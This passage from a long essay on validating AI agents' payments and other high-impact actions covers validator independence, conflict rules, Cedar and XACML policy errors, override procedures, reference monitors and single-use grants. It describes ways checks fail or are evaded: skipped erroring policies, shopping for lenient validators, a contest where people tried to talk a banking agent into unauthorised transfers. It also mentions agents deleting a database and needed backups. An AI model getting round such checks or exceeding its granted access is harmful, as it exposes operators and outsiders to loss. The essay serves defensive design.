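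*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) suggests that models' shared preference for model-written text is a bigger problem than their preference for their own. The paper re-analyses 21,828 choices in which five models picked between a human's description of something and a model's. The models favoured their own writing by 1.9 points on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance in this data. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

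If that preference carries over to payment checks, a well-written justification from the agent could sway any model that reads it, so changing the model family would not help. Withholding the justification might, and classifiers that do not see the agent's reasoning are based on the same idea. None of these experiments required a model to stop a harmful action, so their percentages are only a rough guide to how payment validators would behave.

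### When the party being checked pays the checker

The operator will usually choose and pay the validator. Under Ethereum's ERC-8004, for example, the agent's owner or operator names a validator in each request. Factories, public companies and bond issuers have hired their own checkers for decades, so there is good evidence on what goes wrong with this arrangement.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must have their emissions audited every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 plants. Ordinarily, each plant hired its own auditor. An audit was often priced below the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors did not take all of them. Reported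 readings clustered just below the legal limit. When an independent agency measured the same pollutants at the same places, it found that 29% of the audits had wrongly reported a reading as legal. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but ordinary audits reported only 7% of plants for doing so.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement in four ways:

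- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how the regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

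The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It does show that some more familiar remedies had failed to stop the false readings. The old system already required accreditation, with auditors recertified every two years, and rotation, with no firm allowed to audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could also lose their certificates. Rotation is especially weak if the plant picks the next auditor, because a strict auditor can still expect to lose business.

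Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, since the company that issues a bond often pays the agency to rate it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded rating agencies to require payment upfront. An agency paid upfront has less reason to fear losing its fee over a disappointing rating, but the issuer can still choose another agency next time.

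The $480,000 payment is a weaker case for such remedies than a polluting factory, because the company loses the money if its validator is too lenient. The main conflict is within the company, between the purchasing team, which wants the supplier paid, and the treasury, which has to cover the loss. The treasury should therefore choose the validator.

Operators have much less reason to choose a strict validator when an action would harm someone else, such as the stranger on the gym's waiting list. A scheme like Gujarat's makes more sense for these actions. A body outside the operator could assign validators at random from an approved pool, pay them a flat fee and secretly repeat some of their checks. Software could assign them in a fraction of a second, but somebody would have to fund the pool and decide who belongs in it.

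### What independence costs

Outsiders usually know less about the action. The bank can't tell whether the goods arrived, and an audit firm may not know that this supplier changes banks every year. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, a more independent checker may be less accurate, and the extra errors can cancel out the benefit of independence.

On the earlier figures, a completely independent outsider could know so little that they miss more than three times as many wrong payments as an insider, and still be the better second validator. Two insiders who each miss 10% of wrong payments, with a 30% shared cause, together miss about 3.5%. If the company replaces one of them with an independent outsider who misses a share x, the pair misses 10% × x, which is lower than 3.5% as long as x is below 35%.

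That result is encouraging, but it leaves out false blocks. An outsider who doesn't understand a payment may refuse it to be safe, especially if approving a bad one could lead to a lawsuit. If the outsider and the insider rely on the same altered record, the outsider isn't completely independent and the calculation no longer applies.

The company can give the outside validator more information, but someone has to collect the documents, and opening the ledger and contracts to another firm creates a new way for confidential data to leak. If the agent collects the documents, the validator again sees only what the agent selected. It would be better to give the validator read-only access to the few records it needs, including the history of changes to the supplier's bank details and phone number.

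For the $480,000 payment, two sensible validators might be a program that compares the payment with the order and ledger, and an employee outside the purchasing team who phones the supplier. The company controls both, so neither is organisationally independent of it, but they use different evidence and don't rely on the agent's account. For an ordinary company paying its own money, that is probably more useful than a second AI model from another developer.

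### Naming the validator

Published descriptions of AI agents rarely give enough detail to judge whether a validator is independent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described the tools through which the agent acts, but only four clearly showed that the validator was independent. To qualify, a document had to show that the validator was separate from the component that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically count. One person did most of the classification. The systems may also have controls that their documents don't mention, so these figures don't show how many validators are actually independent.

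One proposal is that anyone who uses the word "verified" should also identify the validator, its source of evidence, how it is separated from the agent, and the rule for stopping the action. If full independence is impossible, they should also disclose what the validator and the agent have in common and what risk remains.

For the payment, "verified" might become: "An accounts clerk outside the purchasing team confirmed the account by phoning the supplier, without seeing the agent's summary. The payment stays blocked without this confirmation. The clerk took the phone number from the same supplier database that the agent uses." The last sentence is the most useful because it shows a reviewer where a fraudster could defeat the check.

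People can only disclose the connections they know about. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. In the discussion of ERC-8354 that Fatonie and colleagues opened, a participant warned that two validator programs with completely different code can still share authors or an interpretation of the specification. The participant built a permanent register in which developers declare where each program came from, but acknowledged that it cannot detect undeclared connections.

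Testing can reveal some of these hidden connections. An operator can give two validators the same payments, all known to be wrong, and count how many both approve. Gorbett and colleagues use a method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It could not expose the rest, in which both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

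## What happens when validators disagree or do not answer?

Independent validators will sometimes disagree. Suppose three of them score the $480,000 payment and return 100, 100 and 0. The average is 67, so a company that pays whenever the average is above 60 will pay. The average alone doesn't show whether one validator rejected the payment outright or all three gave it middling scores. In the discussion of *ERC-8294*, the proposed extension for groups of validators, its developers call averaging yes-or-no verdicts "genuinely meaningless".

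A conflict rule determines how the 0 affects the payment, and the company has to set this rule before any verdicts arrive. Otherwise the purchasing team will argue that two approvals out of three are enough to pay, the treasury will argue that one refusal is enough to block the payment, and the outcome will depend on which team is more stubborn.

### Counting approvals

The simplest rules only count verdicts. The table compares three of these rules, assuming that each validator misses 10% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, and that their errors are independent. The last column uses the earlier figures for the payment, where 2% of such payments are wrong, a wrong one loses $480,000, and stopping a good one costs $2,000.

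| Rule | Bad actions that pass | Good actions stopped | Expected cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal blocks | 0.1% | 14.3% | $289 |
| Two refusals block (majority) | 2.8% | 0.7% | $283 |
| Only three refusals block (any approval suffices) | 27.1% | 0.01% | $2,602 |

If a single refusal blocks an action, a bad action passes only when all three validators miss it (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But a good action also needs all three approvals, which it gets only 85.7% of the time. If validators tend to make the same mistakes, more bad actions would pass than the table shows, both under this rule and under majority voting.

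Letting a single approval suffice is clearly wrong for this payment. The other two rules cost almost the same, but a small change in the share of wrong payments would make one much cheaper than the other. If 4% of payments were wrong, blocking on any refusal would cost $293 per payment and following the majority would cost $552. If only 0.5% were wrong, blocking on any refusal would cost $286 and following the majority $82.

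Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project moves up only if the level below approves it, so any refusal blocks it. In a polyarchy, members work in parallel, and a project goes ahead as soon as any one of them approves it.

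Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to committees that need k approvals from n members. If each member approves with probability a, the project passes with probability

Σ (from j = k to n) [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The best k depends on the members' error rates and on a single number for the stakes. With p for the share of payments that are wrong, L for the loss from a wrong one and D for the cost of stopping a good one, it is

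β = pL / [(1 − p)D]

which comes to about 4.9 for the payment. Requiring three approvals instead of two stops another 2.7% of bad payments and another 13.5% of good ones, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 13.5 / 2.7, or about 5.0. That is why the two rules almost tie.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, though not one more for every new member. If an operator adds a fourth validator but still requires only two approvals, the share of bad actions that pass rises from 2.8% to 5.2%.

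### Weights, authority and referral

A weighted vote suits validators of unequal quality. With the error rates above, an approval divides the odds that the payment is wrong by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10), and a refusal multiplies them by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). Two approvals and one refusal reduce the risk from 2% to about 0.4%, which is roughly where paying and stopping cost the same. If the refusing validator instead rejects only 0.5% of good payments, its refusal multiplies the odds by 180. The risk then rises to about 3.9%, and the company should stop the payment despite the two approvals.

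Weighting validators' votes requires a measured track record for each validator, which few companies will have. Like other scores, a weighted vote can also let good results on some checks outweigh a failure on the one that matters.

Under a fixed order of authority, the treasury's verdict might decide the matter, and purchasing's would count only if the treasury gave none. This is quick and predictable, but a mistake by the highest-ranked validator stands no matter how many others notice it.

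The company can also refer disputes to a person. Suppose a payment runs if no validator refuses it and stops if two or three do, and an employee phones the supplier if only one does. About 13% of payments would need a call. If the call has the same cost and error rates as before, the expected cost would fall to about $62 per payment, less than a quarter of the cost of either of the two better rules in the table.

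Referral works so well because nearly all the bad payments that a majority approves draw an objection from at least one validator. The figure assumes that the employee's errors are independent of the validators' and someone is free to make the call.

### Disagreements about facts, rules and values

This arithmetic applies only when validators answer the same question and have the same goal. Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members share values and differ only in judgment, unlike people in voting theory, who have different preferences. They also assume that members exchange only a yes or a no, because sharing everything they know would be impractical. But validators of a payment can often show one another the evidence.

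Voting is a poor way to settle a factual disagreement between validators. Suppose a supplier gives a clerk one account number over the phone and the company's database contains another. Somebody has to find out which is right, and a third validator can't do that by reading the same database.

Validators can also disagree about the rules even when they agree on the facts. One company policy might require two signatures on payments above $250,000, while another exempts suppliers the company has used for more than ten years. A validator applying either policy is working correctly, and more evidence about the payment won't resolve the disagreement. Whoever owns the policies has to decide which prevails, and should then change the text so the dispute doesn't recur.

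Disagreements about values remain even when everyone accepts the facts and the rules. Purchasing may want to pay an important supplier today, while treasury wants to keep more cash on hand the day before payroll. Neither is making an error, so miss rates don't apply. The person who answers for the loss should decide. If the loss would fall on outsiders, the operator should not have the final say, though it is hard to find anyone who can represent outsiders such as people on a waiting list.

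### How access-control languages combine verdicts

Software that controls access to files often has to combine rules written by different departments. XACML is OASIS's standard language for such rules, and *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is OASIS's draft of its successor. A rule can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (it doesn't cover this request) or Indeterminate (the software could not evaluate it). A "combining algorithm" turns several of these results into one.

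Amazon's open-source policy language, Cedar, uses one fixed method, in which a prohibition overrides any number of permissions and nothing runs without a permission. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies this method to AI agents' tool calls.

| Combining rule | Two permissions, one denial | Two permissions, and a prohibition that fails to evaluate | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
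| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | NotApplicable |
| Cedar | Deny | Allow | Deny |

Some of the algorithms' names are misleading. Deny-unless-permit allows an action if even one rule permits it, no matter how many others deny it. Permit-unless-deny blocks an action if any rule denies it, but allows the action if every rule fails. None of the standard algorithms counts votes, although OASIS lets users define their own algorithms.

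For a mandatory check, deny-overrides is the closest match to "any refusal blocks". If an error prevents a prohibition from being evaluated, a result that would have been Permit becomes Indeterminate, because the prohibition might have applied. An error in evaluating a permission makes no difference if another permission already covers the action. OASIS requires the enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, so NotApplicable and Indeterminate also block the action.

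Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but then a mistake in one new policy could make an application that worked well with 100 policies refuse every request. That concern is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, the kind of example Cedar's documentation uses. Skipping is much riskier when the faulty policy prohibits payments to unconfirmed accounts, because another policy could then allow the payment.

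One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) shows how a check that fails with an error can let a forbidden request through. One policy lets anyone connect to any server, and a second prohibits connections to the administrators' server unless they come through a special network. For requests from outside that network, the surrounding software omits the network field instead of setting it to "false". The prohibition therefore fails with an error, so Cedar skips it and allows the connection.

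Cedar reports the error alongside its decision, so an operator can refuse the action whenever an error appears. The operator has to add that step because Cedar 4.11.0 still handles errors only by skipping the policy that caused them. For high-impact actions, the extra step seems well worth it, even if a faulty policy occasionally stops everything for an hour.

### What a refusal means

A bare "no" doesn't tell anyone what to do next. In ERC-8354, Fatonie and colleagues require every refusal to carry one of three reasons, and each calls for a different response:

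- **A rule refused the action.** For example, the payment exceeds the limit in the supplier's contract. Resubmitting it unchanged is pointless, so someone has to change the payment or appeal.
- **Nothing authorised the action.** The company may have no rule about paying in this currency. Nobody has objected, but somebody with the authority to permit the payment has to do so, and should probably write a rule for the next one.
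- **The validator could not evaluate the action.** Perhaps the ledger was offline. Someone should restore the ledger or supply the missing data, and the agent can then try again.

The guard rejects any verdict whose reason contradicts its yes or no. The draft also requires any system that publishes refusals to keep the reason with each one. An operator that logs every refusal only as "denied" cannot tell an attempted fraud from a broken database.

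Retries need a limit, or an agent may keep resubmitting for hours. Under OASIS's rules, a validator may list the information it lacks, and the requester may add it and resubmit, but the validator must not ask again for anything it has already received. The exchange therefore has to end in a decision or a different error. The list also shows an attacker what to forge, so OASIS advises sending it only when that would not compromise security.

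### Silence and deadlines

An offline validator cannot report that it was unable to evaluate the action, so the company needs a deadline for responses and a rule for what happens if none arrives in time.

Systems usually fail closed, but some treat silence as consent. The XACML mailing-list discussion *Base and Permit-biased PEPs* describes an enforcement point that permits a request if it gets no answer. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, a participant suggests holding a worker's fee in escrow and releasing it after a set time unless the customer disputes the result. This can work for small sums when the customer is certain to be watching. It would be a bad rule for the $480,000, because a thief could make the request on a Friday night, when nobody may be watching.

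The earlier threshold for stopping an action, D / (D + L), also applies when a validator does not answer. Without a verdict, the payment's risk stays at its starting value of 2%, well above the threshold of 0.4%, so the payment should wait. The risk is even higher if an attacker may have silenced the validator.

Requiring every validator to answer can delay many legitimate actions. If three validators must all reply and each does so in time 99% of the time, about 3% of actions will stall. *ERC-8294* lets the party requesting validation choose how many validators to ask, how many must respond and by when. If only two of three must respond, one outage does not stop the action.

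But requiring only a minimum number of approvals also makes it easy to overlook a refusal. Suppose two approvals are enough and the deadline is noon. Two validators approve at 11:50, and the third refuses at 12:05. If late answers are ignored, the action can run despite the refusal. A better rule is to stop waiting for approvals at the deadline but count any refusal that arrives before the action runs.

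Somebody could also leave a refusal out on purpose. In the current design of *ERC-8294*, whoever assembles the verdicts could omit one, and nobody could detect this from the result. A participant suggests three remedies:

- choosing validators by a fixed calculation, so that anyone can work out whose verdict is missing;
- having validators publish their verdicts independently;
- having each validator commit to having responded before the combined result appears.

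A later contribution to *ERC-8294* proposes requiring the result to include every verdict, not only those that made up the quorum, so that a reader can recount them.

Failing closed is dangerous when doing nothing causes harm. Suppose an agent that manages a data centre wants to start a backup cooling pump and the validator doesn't answer. Starting the pump unnecessarily might cost $5,000, while failing to start it when needed could destroy $1 million of equipment. The agent should therefore start the pump unless the probability that it is unnecessary exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,005,000, or about 99.5%.

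The operator should decide this in advance and keep the exception narrow. It might let the agent run that one pump for an hour while an alarm calls an engineer. A general rule of "allow if the validator is down" would be much worse, because anyone able to take the validator offline could bypass it. The patients who waited for drugs in Strom's trial also needed faster decisions rather than automatic approval of every prescription when the pharmacy was busy.

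### Who may override a refusal?

If three validators each independently refuse 5% of good payments, and any one refusal blocks a payment, they will block about one good payment in seven. There has to be an official way to appeal, or people will find unofficial ways around the refusals.

Whoever wants the action done should not decide the appeal. For the payment, that rules out the purchasing team and the agent. The treasurer is a better choice because the treasury covers the loss. If the action could hurt outsiders, someone independent of the operator should decide, or at least have to agree.

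An appeal should also require new evidence about the reason for the refusal. If the clerk refused because the supplier did not recognise the account, a manager's opinion that the supplier is reliable doesn't address that. If the clerk refused because the payment lacked authorisation, the new evidence may be permission from someone entitled to give it.

The record of an override should contain the exact action, the original refusal and its reason, the new evidence, and the name of the person who decided. ERC-8354 helps with part of this. A refusal cannot release an action, but Fatonie and colleagues keep it in the same format as an approval, so an agent can show it to its operator, or an operator to an auditor. The override should cover only the recorded action and expire soon. Somebody should check that any promise attached to it, such as "we will confirm the account tomorrow", was kept.

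Some organisations write emergency overrides into the rules, often under the name "break-glass". NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* gives an example in which a prohibition applies to everyone except accounts marked for emergency use. Exempt accounts still need a separate Cedar policy that allows the action. But if the emergency mark were missing from an ordinary account's record instead of being set to "false", the prohibition would produce an error and Cedar would skip it, so that account could be exempt too.

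An error in a policy can also block someone it should allow. In another example from One Cloud Please, a policy allows logins from the main site or by an emergency account, but its author has misspelled the emergency field. Normal logins work because Cedar skips the second half of the rule when the first half is true. Nobody notices the mistake until an emergency, when the account cannot log in. Operators should test an override before they need it, both with an account that should have it and with one that shouldn't.

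#### Shopping for a friendlier validator

An agent or its owner can get around a refusal by asking another validator. If one approval is enough and each validator independently misses 10% of bad actions, a bad action has a 41% chance of approval if five validators are asked and a 65% chance if ten are. Even a strict conflict rule becomes "any approval suffices" if the agent or owner can keep asking new validators until one approves.

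The best defence is to attach the refusal to the action, so that every later validator sees it and only a successful appeal can lift it. The company should match payments on key details such as the invoice and the receiving account, and treat a slightly different payment as the same case. An exact fingerprint is not enough, because changing the amount by a cent produces a new one.

Preventing the requester from choosing the validator also helps. The fixed calculation suggested for *ERC-8294* could do this, but if it uses a fingerprint of the request, an agent could keep making trivial changes to the request until the calculation picks a lenient validator. Adding a random number that the requester can neither predict nor redraw would prevent that. Limiting attempts is also useful, as OASIS warns that an adversary can exploit even yes-or-no answers if it can make unlimited requests.

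### The payment with one objection

Suppose the company's three validators return these verdicts on the $480,000 payment:

| Validator | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares records | Approve | The invoice, order and delivery match, and nobody has paid yet |
| Treasury officer | Approve | The company can pay and still meet its payroll |
| Accounts clerk | Refuse | The supplier, phoned on its old number, says it has not changed banks |

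A majority vote would send the money to a thief. The earlier calculation, in which two approvals and a refusal left a risk of only 0.4%, doesn't apply because the validators answered different questions. Only the clerk assessed the account. The program didn't check who owns it, and the officer considered only whether the company could afford to pay.

The company should therefore give each validator a veto over its own question, rather than count votes across different questions. It can still use a majority vote when several validators answer the same question, for example when three people independently read a smudged delivery note.

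The payment stops, with "a rule refused the action" as the reason. Purchasing may appeal to the treasurer, but only with new evidence about the account, such as a call by a different employee to a second person at the supplier, again on the old number. If that person also denies that the new account is the supplier's, the refusal stands. The company then restores the old account to its records, and the agent proposes a new payment to that account. The new payment goes through all three checks from the beginning.

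If the second person confirms the new account, the company has conflicting answers about a fact, and the second answer doesn't override the first. The payment should stay blocked until the supplier explains why its staff disagree.

If the treasury officer objects that paying today would leave too little for payroll, the remedy is different. The invoice and the account are fine, so the company can pay on Monday or let the treasurer accept the risk.

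If the clerk gets no answer, the payment misses the day's run and the clerk tries again in the morning. Waiting costs about $2,000, while paying an unconfirmed account carries an expected loss of $9,600.

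## What makes a refusal binding?

The clerk's refusal to approve the $480,000 payment protects the company only if its software cannot send the money without that approval. The people who want the payment made must also be unable to switch off the check or replace the clerk with someone more agreeable. Engineers have worked on the first, technical requirement since the 1970s, but designers of AI agents give much less attention to the second, institutional one.

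### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. A barrier around the computer would not help, because the panel was worried about users who already had legitimate access. An AI agent is in a similar position, since it needs access to the company's tools to do its job.

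The panel recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody subject to the check can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it lifted that limit for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system was too large to serve as the monitor itself, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

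The same requirements apply to a check on an agent. A language model that reviews payments fails the size requirement because nobody can analyse it completely. The company can still use the model's verdict, as long as a short program decides whether all the required verdicts are present and match the payment. That program is the enforcement point, so it has to meet the size requirement, but the model does not.

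Anderson also treats any program that can run without the check as part of the security apparatus, so that program has to meet the same requirements. If a company exempts its payroll script from the payment check, it must protect and test the script as carefully as the check itself.

### Who holds the credential

If only an enforcement point had held a token that could delete PocketOS's database, the agent would have had nothing to find.

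*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to use something. An ordinary access token works in much the same way, so anyone with a copy can use the access it grants. The simplest protection is to keep the payment credential inside the enforcement point, so that the agent's tool calls cannot move money on their own.

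In *Response to Consultation*, an individual's submission to the Financial Stability Board, Erik P sums up a similar design as "no credential, no action" and compares it with a cash machine. A customer can use one bank's card at another bank's machine, but the machine holds the cash until the customer's identity, the account and the relationship between the banks have been checked separately.

Keeping the credential away from the agent is not enough by itself. In the company's original set-up, the agent never held the payment credential, but ordinary software attached it to whatever tool call the model wrote, so the agent had almost as much power as if it had held the credential. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an individual inventor's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists misuse of credentials held this way as a threat. Das, who has patents pending on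 parts of the design, counts a component as an enforcement point only if the action is technically impossible to complete without it.

Das applies the same test to every route to the same effect. If the company can pay suppliers through its accounting package as well as through the agent, the operator has to put both routes behind the check. The company could also ask its bank to reject any payment that lacks the enforcement point's signature, which would protect the money even if somebody had left an old credential in a file.

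### From a decision to a single-use grant

Wu and colleagues separate the decision to approve an action from the power to carry it out. In EBL-Core, the 7,500 USDC transfer to Alice goes through four stages:

1. **Decision.** The check evaluates the exact transfer and returns ALLOW or DENY, with a reason and a record of its reasoning that another program can verify.
2. **Release contract.** The software records the decision together with fingerprints of the transfer, the evidence and the circumstances, the versions of the policies, and the period during which the decision is valid. The contract alone cannot move money.
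3. **Grant.** If the decision was ALLOW and the contract passes verification, the software issues a grant that covers this one transfer. A DENY contract can never produce a grant.
4. **Redemption.** Just before the transfer, the enforcement point confirms that the transfer, policies, evidence and circumstances still match the contract, that every piece of evidence is still VALID, and that nobody has used the grant. The transfer then runs, and the grant's status changes from ISSUED to CONSUMED.

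A grant can also expire, or someone can revoke it. Once it has been used, expired or revoked, it can never become usable again.

Redemption is meant to close the gap between checking an action and running it. Suppose two agents receive the same invoice. Each searches the ledger at 11:00:00, finds no earlier payment, and pays at 11:00:01. Both searches were correct when they ran, but the company has paid twice. Searching again just before payment shortens the gap but doesn't remove it.

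EBL-Core therefore requires the final check, the change in the grant's status and the transfer to happen as one indivisible step. One way to do this is to let a payment run only if the ledger is still at the version that was checked. If both agents checked version 42, the first payment creates version 43, so the other payment fails and needs a new decision.

Wu and colleagues require a single authoritative record of the grant's status to prevent reuse. A unique number on each grant would not be enough, because two machines could each accept the same number before either had a record of the other's acceptance.

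An indivisible step is much harder when the money moves at a bank, because the company can't lock its own records and the bank's together. Das recommends using up the authority before the action or at the same moment. If the company's computer crashes after that, somebody has to ask the bank whether the payment went out before letting the agent try again, which is a nuisance but costs much less than paying twice.

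#### What the tests show

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small program that applies EBL-Core to one kind of financial transfer. It gave the expected decision and reason in all 34 static cases, which included malformed requests, prohibited transfers and missing evidence. It also passed 15 checks on altered records and on the life cycle of grants.

In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant ran at the same time as a request to revoke it. Every trial ended in a valid state, and no transfer followed a revocation.

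These results suggest that the logic works, at least for this kind of transfer, but they don't show that a company using EBL-Core would be secure. The program kept all its grants in its own memory, where a lock made the requests take turns, and the "transfer" was only a test effect. A real payment system usually involves several machines that can crash or lose contact with one another. One hundred trials could also miss a timing fault. A fault that appeared in 2% of trials would have had about a 13% chance of never appearing.

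The tests also can't establish that every payment needs a grant. A company could run EBL-Core perfectly but still have an old payment tool that works without it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They say anyone making claims about a real deployment should state which effects it protects, which components can produce those effects, where those components check grants, who is trusted with its keys, and which other routes are closed.

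### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a simpler design that already works with several common agent frameworks, the software that runs agents. The framework contains a hook, a piece of code that pauses each tool call until a policy program answers. The program refuses the call if any of these is true:

- the agent's passport is not active;
- the passport does not list this kind of action;
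- no policy exists for the action;
- the passport's identity checks are too weak for the action;
- the call breaks a rule in the policy.

The program decides without using an AI model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. The specification also allows it to refer a call to a person, but the software described in March 2026 did not yet do this.

Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the design in a public contest called Vault. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for succeeding at the hardest of five levels. By March, the contest had produced 4,437 policy decisions in 1,151 sessions. The easiest and hardest levels used the same hook but very different policies.

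| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any payee, high limits | No permitted actions, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

In 202 of the attempts at the easiest level, the model did not request a transfer. The policy program refused only five of the rest. Participants also persuaded the model to request a transfer in several other sessions, but the policy program refused because the transfer broke a limit or went to an unlisted recipient.

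The contest is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't change the policy program's answer. But a policy with no permitted actions and a $0 limit refuses everything, so the contest is very weak evidence that the program can tell good transfers from bad ones. Elsewhere, Uchibeke describes the hardest level as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits. That would be a more realistic test, but Uchibeke doesn't report how many legitimate transfers went through.

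Participants also chose their own levels, relied mainly on persuasion and rarely attacked the software itself. Anderson was already sceptical of such tests in 1972. Every "tiger team" (a group hired to break into a system) known to the panel had succeeded, and Anderson argued that a failed attempt would still not have shown whether the system was secure. The same objection applies to an unclaimed prize, although it is somewhat better evidence than no test.

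The delay was small. Excluding network travel time, the online service took a median of 53 or 54 milliseconds, depending on the configuration, and 99% of requests took no more than 77, based on 1,000 requests per configuration. Running the check on the agent's own machine took a median of 174 milliseconds because each check had to start a separate program. A task with 100 tool calls would spend about five seconds waiting for the online service, so speed is a poor reason to skip a check based on fixed rules.

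The hook's main weakness is that it works only if the framework calls it every time. If an update accidentally removes the hook, a tool with a working credential can still run, whereas in a properly installed EBL-Core system the action can't happen without a grant. An operator could combine the two designs by having the enforcement point attach the credential only after it receives the policy program's signed "allow".

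### What a monitor cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor cannot enforce some good rules, however well engineers build it, because it has a record of the steps so far but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

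Write P(σ) if a run σ obeys the rule, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of that run. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets these conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself. A system obeys the rule if P(σ) holds for every possible run σ.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, it stays false whatever follows τ.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

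Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they require that something bad never happens, such as paying an unconfirmed account. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always pay a waiting invoice later. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it should halt the agent, and halting it wouldn't get the invoice paid. In an example from online commerce, Schneider shows that a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serving that customer, but can't guarantee the service, because the seller may stop acting altogether.

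Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Pay within thirty days" does identify a bad event, a missed deadline, but a monitor can't prevent it because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

A monitor also cannot enforce confidentiality exactly, but for a different reason. Checking whether an agent's messages reveal a secret requires comparing them with what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor can examine only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file", but this also blocks harmless messages. At the extreme, a rule that blocks every action, such as a $0 limit on a payment agent, prevents all bad actions but makes the agent useless.

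*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also suppress a program's steps and insert steps of their own. In the earlier example of an agent moving a car-rental firm's bookings, such a monitor could hold back the command to shut down the old system until the check had approved opening the new one. It could then run both commands, so customers would not be left without a way to book.

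This works only if the step can wait and the agent doesn't need its result in the meantime. A monitor that takes its own actions also needs more code and credentials, which makes it harder to keep small enough to test completely.

#### Harm from many acceptable steps

Suppose a company keeps seven nightly backups of a database and asks an agent to free some disk space. The check permits the agent to delete a backup as long as another copy exists. The agent deletes the six oldest backups one at a time, and each deletion passes. The next day, the company discovers that the database became corrupted three days ago, so the only backup left contains corrupted data.

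The check failed because its rule tested only whether one other copy existed, and did not account for what earlier deletions had removed. Schneider's limit doesn't explain this failure, because "Always keep a backup that is at least five days old" is a safety property, which a monitor could enforce.

Uchibeke acknowledges a similar weakness in version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport, which evaluates each call independently. The sample passport has a daily limit, but the program can't apply it unless something supplies the day's running total. A draft of version 1.1 adds totals over a moving period. Das would also carry the count over when one agent delegates work to another, because otherwise each new agent would start from zero.

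A running total helps only when someone can define a limit for it. An agent that gives one supplier slightly more business every month may eventually make the company dependent on that supplier, even though no single order was clearly wrong. A person who reviews the pattern of orders every few months will probably catch this more reliably than a check on each order.

### Who can switch the check off?

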